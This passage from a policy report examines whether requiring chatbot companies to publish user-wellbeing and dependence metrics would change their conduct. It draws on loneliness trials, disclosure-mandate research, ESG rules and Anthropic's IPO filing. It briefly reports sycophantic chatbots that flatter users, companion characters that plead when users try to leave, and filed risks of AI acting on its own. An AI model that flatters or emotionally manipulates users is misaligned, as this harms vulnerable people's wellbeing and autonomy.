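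The trial's best-known result, that heavier users did worse, is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to chat beyond the minimum. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the holidays or the season could explain this.

Kirk and colleagues, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, varied the chatbot's personality instead. They assigned 2,028 British adults to versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and had them talk for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones increased sadness at the end of conversations, a sign of attachment, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. They had no discernible effect on emotional or social health, so the study found neither the harm that critics expect nor the benefit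 that users might hope for.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans that compared a chatbot that affirmed users' views with a neutral one. Users of the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, and users of the neutral one rated theirs at 5.70. The two groups spent as much time with other people and did not differ in general mood.

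The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is the closest public test of what happens when people stop using AI assistants. It randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Those who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely, by about 0.1 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Their emotional state and broader wellbeing didn't change significantly.

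This is good evidence that a useful assistant can make people a little lonelier, but the result needs repeating. The researchers designed the trial to detect an effect three times as large. Participants knew which group they were in, and 86% of the two-week group finished, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, an offer that the most dependent users would probably refuse.

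The results of these trials conflict in places. In the sycophancy trial, people's satisfaction with their social lives changed but the time they spent with others didn't. When people gave up AI, they spent more time with others but weren't clearly more satisfied. The results are more consistent for general wellbeing, which hardly changed in any of the last three trials. A company that published only an overall happiness score would probably have reported no effect in any of them. Loneliness and time with other people seem to be more sensitive measures, at least over a few weeks.

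### Benefits that a count of harms would miss

Chatbots also help some people. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders had significantly fewer symptoms after using a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* cites experiments in which AI companions temporarily reduced loneliness. These findings may be consistent with the benefits of giving up ChatGPT, because a therapy chatbot differs from a general assistant, and someone who feels less lonely for an hour may still see fewer people over a year.

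The same person can be better off and dependent. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research on companion chatbots that identified a group of "satisfied dependents," who were less lonely than other users but scored higher on problematic use. A dependence indicator would record their problematic use but miss their lower loneliness.

Suppose one app makes 3% of its users lonelier and 10% less lonely, while another makes 2% lonelier and helps nobody. A law requiring companies to report only harm would make the second app look better. A questionnaire that measures both improvement and decline avoids this problem, and comparing users' answers with those of a holdout group can show how much of the improvement the product caused.

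### What companies could publish now

Some of these metrics are ready for publication, while others would mislead people even if every company measured them honestly.

| Metric | Ready for | What should come with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent and night use, at high percentiles and by account age | Publication now, including comparisons of similar products | A common definition of an active user |
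| Loneliness and time with other people, from a standard questionnaire | Publication now, as a description of users | A random sample and the response rate |
| Share of users who explicitly mention suicidal plans, or say they can't cope without the chatbot | Trends within one company | The classifier's error rates and a fixed definition |
| Differences between a holdout and other users | Trends within one large company | The size of both groups and the margin of error |
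| Share of users who are dependent, compared across companies | Not ready | An agreed definition and a shared validation set |
| Distress and dependence among minors, or in languages without separate testing | Not ready | Error rates for each group |
| Number of people a chatbot has harmed | Not ready | Long experiments that include heavy users |

Companies will want to improve their classifiers, which would make new figures hard to compare with earlier ones. They could run the old and new versions on the same quarter's chats and publish both results, so readers could see how much of a change came from the new classifier.

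Parents and journalists would most like to compare companies with one another, and a regulator could do a lot to make that possible. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released the instructions for their classifiers. A regulator could write a common definition, collect several thousand chats from consenting users in different languages, and have clinicians label them. Every company would then run its classifier on the same chats and publish its error rates. This sample would be too small to measure a false alarm rate of 0.1% precisely, but it would be large enough to identify a classifier that missed half the real cases or routinely flagged harmless text such as sad song lyrics.

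## Whether publishing a number changes what companies do

Researchers have found that some disclosure mandates improved the outcomes companies had to report, typically by 5% to 20%. Other mandates had little effect, and the evidence for the two most famous successes is weaker than it first seemed. The mandates that worked had advantages that a law on chatbot wellbeing metrics would only partly share.

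### Why a company might respond

The best-known account of when disclosure works is *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil. It argues that disclosure works when users factor the information into their decisions and the company factors users' responses into its own. For example, diners see a C hygiene grade in a restaurant window and eat elsewhere, and the owner notices the lost business and cleans the kitchen. This fails if diners don't see the grade, don't care about it or have nowhere else to eat, or if the owner can't afford to improve.

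George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman reviewed the research on disclosure requirements in 2014 and found a "paucity of data supporting the efficacy of such policies." But they found that companies often change their behavior even when their customers don't. Managers may overestimate how many people will read the figures, or they may discover a problem only because they have to measure it.

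Few ChatGPT users will read a quarterly table of wellbeing metrics, so a mandate will probably do little if companies respond only to their customers' choices. It could still work if managers respond to the prospect of publication itself.

### The two most famous successes

In December 1997, a month after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County ordered restaurants to display their hygiene grades in the window. The county had inspected restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the results. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) studied 13,544 restaurants before and after the rule, drawing on differences in when cities within the county adopted it. It estimated that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Restaurants' revenue was unrelated to their hygiene scores before the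 rule, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

Jin and Leslie also compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and concluded that the grades had cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people cited Jin and Leslie's result in 61% of the adoption debates the paper identified.

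Ho and colleagues then showed that the result was probably a coincidence. A large salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch, had hit Southern California a few years before grading began, and cases were already falling across the region. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighboring Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy, they found much the same apparent effect.

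In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell relative to California as a whole, but acknowledged that the fall was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak is a simpler explanation.

Ho and colleagues did not retest the findings on scores and revenue. But the rise in scores is harder to interpret without the hospital result, which Jin and Leslie had used to argue that kitchens were cleaner and that inspectors hadn't just become more generous. The Transparency Policy Project notes some evidence that inspectors did become more lenient over time.

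There is other evidence that diners and restaurants respond to hygiene information. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a study in which Yelp, the review website, showed San Francisco's hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. An alert for the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert also became less likely to get a second one.

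The other famous success is the US Toxics Release Inventory. Since 1987, manufacturing plants with at least ten employees have had to report their releases of listed chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures. Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and were still falling in 2023, according to the EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025).

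Nobody tracked these releases before 1987, so researchers can't directly compare plants' behavior before and after the rule. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui (2005) instead compared oil refineries under stricter and looser state and local pollution rules. Bui concluded that disclosure may have contributed to the decline in releases, but that much of the decline was a by-product of ordinary limits on other air pollutants.

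Some of the decline may not be real, because plants that use less than a threshold amount of a chemical don't have to report it. Bennear (2008) estimated in *What do we really know?* that plants that stopped reporting for this reason could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. The total weight of chemicals can also be a poor measure of harm. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp found in *Information Disclosure Policy* that states' efforts to publicize the raw data reduced the pounds released but had little effect on health risks.

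*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article, goes further and argues that the inventory doesn't cause companies to pollute less. That is too strong, since Bui's findings don't rule out some effect. The article itself cites anecdotes of companies that cut their releases soon after the rule began, apparently because they had never added them up before.

### Comparing companies inside and outside a rule

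The evidence is better when a mandate covers some companies and leaves out similar ones. Researchers can then compare how much each group changed, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to include safety records in their financial reports. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared their mines with those of other owners. Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines, while productivity fell by 0.9%, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* The safety records were already on a government website, so the rule mainly put them where investors would notice them. The main doubt is whether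 registered companies became more careful for another reason, such as closer attention from safety inspectors.

Britain made a similar change in 2013, when it began requiring listed companies incorporated in the UK to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The EU's emissions trading system already made most of the data on individual European plants public, but readers had to work out which company owned each plant. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, used this plant data to compare the British companies with listed companies elsewhere in Europe. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins.

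The size of this effect is uncertain. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2020) put it at 14% to 18% in an earlier draft, and Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated about 16%. The plant data covers only Europe, so it would miss any emissions that companies moved elsewhere. The same regulations also introduced other environmental and social reporting duties, which may have caused part of the fall.

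Pay-gap reporting provides some of the best evidence. Since 2018, British employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish the gap between men's and women's pay. *Pay transparency and gender equality* (Blundell, Duchini and colleagues, 2025) compares firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it. It classifies firms by their size in 2015, so firms that cut staff to escape the rule couldn't distort the comparison. Reporting narrowed the hourly pay gap by 19%, from about £2.60 to about £2.10.

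The gap narrowed because men's pay grew more slowly, partly through smaller increases in bonuses and fewer promotions, and not because women's pay rose to meet it. *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues, 2022) found that a 2006 Danish law narrowed the gap by 13%, also mainly by slowing the growth of men's wages. These rules made pay more equal but did much less to raise women's pay. A chatbot company could similarly reduce the share of users who are attached to its chatbot by making it colder to everyone, without improving the attached users' lives.

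The published British figures barely showed the improvement. Among reporting firms, the median pay gap averaged 12% in the first year and stayed between 12% and 13% in later years, according to Blundell and colleagues. A journalist following only these figures would have concluded that the rule had failed. Either the gap would have widened without the rule, or the rule had a larger effect on firms near the cutoff than on bigger ones.

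### Rules that changed little

Since 2012, French law has required companies with more than 500 employees to publish a carbon report and update it every few years. Bourveau, Garel and Romec (2024), in *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure*, looked for reports from 2,124 private companies between 2014 and 2021 and found that only 53% had filed any. Companies in carbon-intensive industries were less likely to file, so the reports readers most needed were often missing.

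Bourveau and colleagues found no sign of active enforcement, and the fine was initially only €1,500. Many of the companies that filed reports left out their methods, which made their figures hard to compare, and only 2% mentioned an external audit in their plans to cut emissions. The reports were posted on a government agency website that few people visit. We can't tell from the study how much the law changed emissions overall, but publication clearly put little pressure on companies that ignored the law.

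Austria's 2011 pay transparency law made companies give their employees pay figures by gender and occupation. Blundell and colleagues cite research with good data that found no effect on wages or the pay gap, possibly because the figures weren't public. That can't be the whole explanation, since Danish companies also gave their figures only to employees, and the gap there narrowed.

### Companies that changed when customers didn't

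A US rule requires water suppliers to send their customers a yearly report on water quality. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* cites research that found suppliers reduced water quality violations by as much as 40% after the rule took effect. They did so even though most households can't choose another supplier, and the EPA found in a 2011 review that the public considered the reports "confusing, misleading, and alarming." Suppliers may have feared a public outcry, or better monitoring may have helped them find problems sooner.

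California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. Shoppers largely ignore the warnings, but many companies have changed their products to avoid having to give them. The threat of lawsuits is an important reason, since Proposition 65 leads to far more litigation than most disclosure rules.

Both cases support Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman's finding that publishing a number can change what companies do even when customers don't react. They don't show that publication works without outside pressure, which can come from officials and lawyers instead of customers. Bui concluded that the Toxics Release Inventory most likely influenced refineries because state and local governments used the data to write stricter rules.

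### What the successful rules had in common

The more successful mandates generally required companies to publish a simple number that people could compare and act on, that the companies could afford to improve, and that outsiders checked.

| Mandate | What people could compare | Who could act | Cost of improving | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles hygiene grades | One letter | Diners | A cleaner kitchen | County inspectors | Scores up 5%; health effect doubtful |
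| US mine safety records | Injuries and citations | Investors | Productivity down 0.9% | Federal safety regulator | Citations down 11%, injuries down 13% |
| UK carbon reports | Total emissions | Investors and customers | No clear effect on margins | Verified data from European plants | Emissions down about 8% |
| UK pay-gap reports | Percentage gaps | Employees and job applicants | Slower growth in men's pay | Fines for not publishing, but firms calculate their own figures | Gap down 19% |
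| US Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds of each chemical | Mainly state and local governments | Varied by plant | Very few checks | Effect unclear |
| French carbon reports | Emissions, often with no stated method | No clear audience | Varied by industry | Almost none | 47% of private companies never filed |

Six cases can't prove that all four conditions are necessary. The British pay-gap rule, for example, worked even though firms calculated their own figures. But pay is much easier to measure than emotional dependence, and the government gave firms detailed instructions for calculating the gap.

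### A simple number for chatbots

Chatbot companies don't yet have an equivalent of the hygiene grade, for which county inspectors applied the same rules to every restaurant. Each company uses its own definitions.

Even an accurate figure for the share of dependent users might not help someone choose a chatbot. If one company reported 0.15% and another 0.30%, a parent might reasonably ignore both numbers because they are so small. A letter grade would be clearer, but a regulator would have to decide how much dependence each grade allows.

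People also want different things from chatbots. Leslie, one of the two economists who studied the Los Angeles grades, warned that report cards for health insurers might not work as well because some customers want the lowest price and others want the best care (Stanford GSB, 2005). Someone who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets doesn't need it to be warm, but a widower may have chosen it for its warmth. Separate grades for general assistants and companion apps would help a little, but people use ChatGPT for both purposes.

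Simple facts about safeguards, such as whether an app points suicidal users to help, are closer to a restaurant hygiene grade. They would be most useful in the app store, where people would see them before downloading the app, just as diners saw the grade in the window before sitting down. But these facts only describe what the company does and don't measure users' wellbeing.

### Whether users would switch

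For many people, changing chatbots is easier than changing banks. A student who wants help with chemistry can switch to a free rival in a minute and lose almost nothing, but someone whose chatbot has stored two years of conversations about a divorce would have to start again without that history.

Users who are attached to a chatbot would probably be the last to leave it. The thumbs-up ratings studied by Sharma and colleagues suggest that they may even like the conversations that could harm them. Some lonely people might take a high attachment figure as a recommendation, because they could use it to find a chatbot that other people had grown fond of. No law has yet made companies publish such a figure, so we can't observe how attached users would react.

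Good information doesn't always change choices much, even when people have strong reasons to use it. Ho and colleagues cite a study which found that report cards for nursing homes made patients only slightly more likely to choose higher-rated homes.

Published figures are more likely to influence people who haven't yet become attached to a chatbot. A parent choosing a child's first chatbot can still compare products calmly. A school district could refuse to buy a chatbot for 20,000 students unless the company's figures for minors were acceptable, and it would have staff to read them. However, neither could do much to protect an adult who downloads a companion app alone.

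Employees might also put pressure on companies. In *UK gender pay gap reporting*, Blundell writes that women are strongly averse to working for employers with large pay gaps, which gives those employers a reason to change. AI companies compete for scarce researchers, some of whom might not want to work for the company with the worst dependence figure. This is less certain than the pay-gap case because a dependence figure, unlike a pay gap, doesn't affect an employee's own income.

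Investors are a possible audience for published figures, but state officials have the most power, and some are already suing OpenAI. The figures would give officials evidence for new rules and lawsuits, even if no users switched to another chatbot. A chatbot mandate would therefore probably work more like Proposition 65 than like the Los Angeles grades, and its effect would depend heavily on whether officials used the figures.

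### Whether a better score would cost revenue

Companies in the successful cases could improve without giving up much. Productivity at the mines fell by 0.9%, and the British carbon emitters' margins didn't clearly change. Firms that narrowed their pay gaps by slowing men's pay growth saved on wages. In a working paper on the Danish law, Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues (2019) found no effect on profits, probably because lower productivity offset the savings.

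Some improvements to chatbots should cost companies similarly little. Companies can improve replies to suicidal users through training and testing, without losing many customers. OpenAI's October 2025 update greatly improved its test scores for such replies without a disclosure mandate. Publishing how often chatbots fail people in crisis could encourage slower companies to make similar improvements.

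Reducing attachment is harder because the qualities that foster it may also attract ordinary users. Losing only the attached users would seem to matter little to a large company. Even if the 1.8 million weekly users who may be unusually attached to ChatGPT were all paying subscribers and canceled, OpenAI would lose less than 2% of its subscribers.

But a company can't easily make its chatbot less engaging for only those 1.8 million people. If it made the chatbot less flattering for everyone and 3% of users left for a warmer rival, it would lose 36 million weekly users, 20 times the number it was trying to help. We don't know that so many would leave, but users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release seemed to like it, so OpenAI has some reason to fear that a less agreeable model would be less popular.

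A company could reduce this cost by acting only when it detects a problem. It might suggest a break after three hours of conversation, or stop a companion character from pleading when someone tries to leave. Most users would rarely notice such changes. But the company would have to identify vulnerable users fairly accurately, and some people would resent being treated as patients.

Companion apps have much more to lose. Suppose an app has 100,000 subscribers and 20,000 of them are strongly attached to their characters. If a change that reduced attachment led half of those 20,000 to cancel, the app would lose a tenth of its subscribers. A small company could have to lay off staff as a result, so it might prefer to publish one embarrassing figure a year.

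A mandate would make every company report, but it wouldn't stop users from moving to the warmest chatbot. Bernstein argues for binding safety standards because no company can safely become less engaging alone. That argument is therefore strongest when applied to users' attachment to chatbots. It is weaker for replies to users in crisis, which a company can improve without much risk of losing users to a less careful competitor.

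### Who would check the figures

Outsiders could check the most important facts in several of the successful cases. An inspector can enter a kitchen or a mine, and the EU's emissions system requires plants to have their data verified. But each AI company holds its users' conversations, writes its own classifier and chooses the cutoff. An auditor would need a sample of chats as well as the final percentage.

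Inspection is also an imperfect check. *Fudging the Nudge*, an analysis of more than 700,000 restaurant inspections, found serious flaws in how grading worked in practice, and the Transparency Policy Project describes significant inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Psychiatrists reading chats for signs of dependence would probably disagree more often than restaurant inspectors do.

In France, the companies with the most to hide were less likely to file, and small AI companies might also fail to report. People would notice a missing report from a large AI company, but a small companion app may have no press coverage and no lawyers. Yet small apps might learn the most from having to measure. An app like Chub AI, which didn't look for self-harm in users' messages, would be measuring it for the first time, like the plants that first added up their toxic releases in 1987. A regulator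 would need a list of the companies covered and a fine large enough to matter to them.

It would also be difficult to check whether the mandate was working. Suppose it reduced the true share of dependent users by 10%, an effect similar to those in the mine and carbon studies. If 0.15% of users were dependent before, ChatGPT would have 180,000 fewer dependent users in a typical week. But if the classifier caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 unaffected users, the reported share would fall by only about 6%. A new model or a change in who uses ChatGPT could easily hide that decline.

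Researchers couldn't copy the British pay-gap study, because there are only a handful of large chatbot companies and no group of similar companies just below a size cutoff to compare them with. They could compare states with and without a mandate, but a company that improved its chatbot for one state would probably release the same version everywhere, so the comparison would understate the mandate's effect.

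Figures from before the mandate would therefore be especially valuable. The Toxics Release Inventory has none, so researchers were still arguing about its effect decades later. A chatbot law could avoid this by requiring companies to run their classifiers on stored conversations from the year before the law passed and publish those results before any others. Lawmakers would have to ask for this early, since companies may delete old conversations.

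## What ESG reporting suggests about investor pressure

Investors would probably respond to wellbeing figures only when the figures pointed to a lawsuit, a new law or lost revenue. The history of ESG reporting, in which companies report on environmental, social and governance matters, also suggests that investors would struggle to compare companies. Even if investors pressed for changes at Meta and Anthropic, the founders could outvote them.

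### Two meanings of "material"

Companies generally have to report only material information, meaning information important to the report's readers. Under financial materiality, a company reports whatever could affect its own value. Under double materiality, it must also report its significant effects on people and the environment, even if those effects cost it nothing.

The choice of materiality test can decide whether user wellbeing appears in a report. The 1.8 million weekly users who may be unusually attached to ChatGPT must make up less than 2% of its subscribers, so OpenAI's accountants could reasonably conclude that losing them wouldn't matter much to investors. But serious harm to even a tenth of them would surely be material under the double materiality test.

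Harm to users can become financially material if it leads to large damages or a ban. Until then, investors focused on financial materiality may even reward companies for it. Suppose a fifth of a companion app's subscribers say they couldn't cope without it. Those people will seldom cancel, so an analyst might treat the figure as a sign of reliable revenue and recommend the shares. An investor who expects regulators to step in might sell. Publishing a dependence indicator therefore wouldn't necessarily make a company's share price fall.

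US securities law uses financial materiality. Since a 1976 Supreme Court decision, a fact has been material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The EU uses double materiality, so its rules are the better test of whether ESG reporting would cover chatbot users.

### The EU's standard on consumers and end-users

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in 2022, requires large companies to publish a yearly sustainability statement and have it audited, though less thoroughly than their accounts. One of the standards for these statements, ESRS S4, covers matters affecting consumers and end-users, such as privacy, health and safety, and the protection of children, so dependence on a chatbot could fall within it.

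Under the revised *ESRS S4* (2026) from EFRAG, which advises the European Commission on these standards, a company has to report on consumers and end-users only "if this topic relates to material impacts, risks and opportunities." The company itself first assesses which topics are material, so a chatbot provider that never looked for dependence among its users might sincerely conclude that it had none to report.

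S4 mostly requires narrative disclosure. The original 2023 version had five requirements, covering a company's policies on users, how it consults them, how they can complain and have harm put right, what it does about material impacts, and its targets. The revision merges the consultation and complaints requirements, according to Ciferi, an online guide to the standards. Neither version requires a specific figure, such as the share of users harmed. A chatbot company could describe its parental controls and break reminders and set a target for the share of test replies that pass, without estimating how many users were in trouble.

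The EU then scaled back its reporting rules. The original directive covered large companies with as few as 250 employees, but the 2026 amendments limit it to those with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. The Commission adopted the revised standards on 3 July 2026. They keep double materiality but require fewer data points, according to EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting* (2026).

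A late change to the revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) could matter a great deal for wellbeing. BDO's *EC adopts delegated acts on revised ESRSs and on voluntary standard* (2026) explains that companies "shall not" report immaterial information except in defined circumstances. This is meant to stop companies from burying readers in trivia. But a company that decides user dependence is immaterial now has a legal reason to leave it out, and outsiders who suspect the decision was wrong won't have the data to show it.

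The revised standards become mandatory for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2027, according to Grant Thornton (2026), so the first compulsory reports under them will appear in 2028. Groups based outside the EU, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, start a year later.

The employee threshold also works poorly for AI companies, because a few people can run a product that millions use. WhatsApp had about 55 employees and 450 million users when Facebook bought it in 2014. Nomi, the companion app with seven staff and no dedicated safety team, would fall far below the threshold.

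### Why ratings of the same company disagree

Many investors rely on ratings from specialist agencies, which turn companies' sustainability reports and other data into a score. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores of six prominent agencies and found an average correlation of 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Credit ratings from Moody's and S&P have a correlation above 0.9.

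Berg and colleagues traced the disagreement to three sources. Agencies consider different topics (scope), give them different importance (weight), and judge the same topic by different indicators (measurement). For example, one agency might judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of workers who sue. Measurement caused 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight only 6%. The researchers also found a halo effect, in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced the scores it gave on particular topics.

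Rival dependence indicators would probably have the same problem. Suppose three analysts compare two companion apps:

- One counts users who chat after midnight at least three times a week, and finds 4% on the first app and 2% on the second.
- Another counts users who write that they can't cope without the chatbot, and finds 0.1% on the first app and 0.3% on the second.
- The last surveys users about lost sleep, work and time with other people, and finds 3% on both.

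An investor could use these results to justify investing in either app or in neither. The first app may simply be popular with night-shift nurses, and the second may encourage people to confide more. Agreeing on how important dependence is wouldn't help much, because the analysts disagree about which users are dependent.

A credit rating predicts whether a borrower will repay, which can eventually be checked. ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome to check them against, so Berg (2025), in *Aggregate Confusion*, expects them to keep diverging. Users' dependence on an AI app also lacks such an outcome, since a user who deletes the app may have recovered or may have moved to another one.

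Disagreement doesn't make ratings worthless. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) treat each agency's score as a noisy signal and find useful information in it, especially about the relationship between ESG performance and stock returns. Combining several scores can reduce the noise. If the six agencies were all trying to measure the same thing, with errors of similar size that were independent of one another, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that 54% of the variation in a single score was real. For the average of all six, the share would rise to 88%:

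6 × 0.54 / (1 + 5 × 0.54) = 0.88

If each chatbot company published only its own indicator, investors would have one noisy reading per company and couldn't average out the errors. They would need either several indicators from each company or enough raw data for independent analysts to calculate their own.

Berg favors standardizing what companies disclose but doubts that regulators should standardize how rating agencies interpret it. Berg, Jay and colleagues warn that a standard rating "would set in stone an imperfect measure." For chatbots, a regulator could apply this advice by requiring every company to give the same questionnaire to a random sample of users and publish the answers. Analysts could then argue about how many bad answers amount to dependence. Separating disclosure from interpretation is harder with a classifier, because a company that reports the share of dependent users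 has already decided what counts as dependence.

### Whether ESG mandates change conduct

Companies can also respond to ESG mandates by hiring people to write better reports. The British carbon rule is good evidence that some do more than that, because researchers could check emissions against data from individual plants.

An earlier EU directive, from 2014, required large listed companies, banks and insurers to report on social and environmental matters. Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann (2022) found that companies covered by it increased their social and environmental activities, with the largest increases among those that had previously done least. The companies began making these changes before the directive took effect, so investors can't have been reacting to the new reports. Managers may have wanted to have good results to report. However, the study measured activities with an ESG agency's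 data, which could also improve when a company starts documenting what it already does.

China offers better evidence on whether reporting changes what companies do. In 2008 it began requiring some listed companies to report on social responsibility, without requiring them to spend anything on it. Chen, Hung and Wang (2018) found that wastewater and sulfur dioxide pollution fell in the cities most affected by the rule, while the reporting companies became less profitable. Profits should not have fallen if shareholders had pushed for the change because it was good for business, so pressure from officials or the public is a more likely explanation. Chatbot companies may face the same kind of pressure.

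### Shareholder votes at Meta

The closest precedent for investors demanding wellbeing metrics comes from Meta. In 2023 and 2024, shareholders asked its board to adopt targets for child safety and publish an annual report with quantitative metrics, so they could judge whether harm to children on its platforms was falling. The board opposed the proposals, arguing that Meta already had many safety tools and published reports on how it enforces its rules.

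The proposal received roughly a sixth of the votes in 2023 and slightly more in 2024. This looks like a heavy defeat, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls about 61% of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. If he voted against the 2023 proposal and three-quarters of the other votes were used, about half of the other shareholders' votes went in favor:

0.167 × (61 + 29) / 29 = 0.52

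Many of Meta's investors evidently wanted the metrics, but their support had little direct power because Zuckerberg could defeat the proposal alone and such proposals are usually only advisory. A disclosure mandate would have given these shareholders the metrics without his consent. They would still have lacked the votes to act on a bad result, though they could have sold their shares.

### Anthropic's move to the stock market

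Anthropic now offers a more direct test of investor pressure on chatbot companies. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 and sold about 956 million of them (Anthropic, 2026), for roughly $79 billion before fees.

Anthropic's outside shareholders, like Meta's, can't win an ordinary vote against founders who stay united. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. A proposal for wellbeing metrics could therefore win every other vote and still lose. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. Investors who want wellbeing figures might do better to persuade the trustees than to organize a vote.

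Anthropic's IPO filing mostly describes Claude's users as customers. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has 11,900 customers that spend more than $100,000, and that people who use the business version for work other than coding bring in less than $75 a month on average. These figures help investors forecast revenue, but they don't measure users' wellbeing, such as whether someone who talks to Claude every night is getting enough sleep.

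Anthropic discloses far more about danger. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company devotes about 90 of the filing's roughly 300 pages to risks, including existential ones, and concedes that its safeguards against misuse and misbehavior "are incomplete." *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights threats including AI acting on its own, cyberattacks and a dispute with the Pentagon.

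In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) reports that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, is mainly concerned with workers who stop checking AI output, not with emotional dependence. But his general criticism, that Anthropic describes harms to other people as possible costs to itself, applies to both. Financial materiality requires companies to describe harms this way.

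Anthropic could defend this emphasis because it sells largely to businesses and estimates that only 2.9% of Claude conversations are about emotional support, advice or companionship. A company whose main product was an AI girlfriend would find it much harder to argue that users' attachment was irrelevant to investors.

Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement," about harms to other people. US law already provides a modest basis for one. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. It must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has served both those people and that purpose. But the board chooses the standards for this report, and Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures so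 far describe effort rather than results. The trustees could ask for a prevalence estimate in the next report without waiting for a new law.

### When a metric misleads investors

US securities law does more to punish misleading figures than to make companies publish new ones. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that shareholders can't sue under the main antifraud rule over pure silence, but they can sue over half-truths. A listed chatbot company could therefore mislead investors if it cited an accurate fall in average daily use as evidence of healthier habits while knowing that its heaviest users were chatting for longer.

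The rules are stricter for the documents a company uses to go public. Investors who bought the shares can sue the company over a materially false or misleading statement in them without proving that anyone intended to deceive.

Warnings about risk can mislead as well. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges that it had told investors user data might be misused when it knew this had already happened. By the same reasoning, a listed company would be unwise to tell investors only that some users "may" become dependent if it had already identified thousands of dependent users with its own classifier.

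SEC guidance from 2020 covers metrics that companies choose to report alongside their accounts. Under this guidance, a company should define the metric, explain how the metric is calculated and why it is useful, and disclose any important change of method. Applying the same approach to a wellbeing metric would address several weaknesses of OpenAI's 2025 figures, including the lack of any commitment to keep the definition stable.

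Investors are likely to enforce these rules mainly for figures that move share prices. In 2021 Twitter agreed to pay $809.5 million to settle a suit by shareholders who said it had misled them about user growth and engagement. Shareholders who sue for fraud must show that the deception cost them money. If a company understated the share of dependent users and its share price barely moved when the truth came out, shareholders would have little to claim, even if the error had misled thousands of parents.

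A listed company that voluntarily publishes a wellbeing figure therefore takes on some legal risk that a competitor avoids by publishing nothing. Its lawyers may well advise against publishing, so there is good reason to doubt that going public will make AI companies more open about their users' wellbeing unless a law requires disclosure.

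## What the EU's risk assessments have shown

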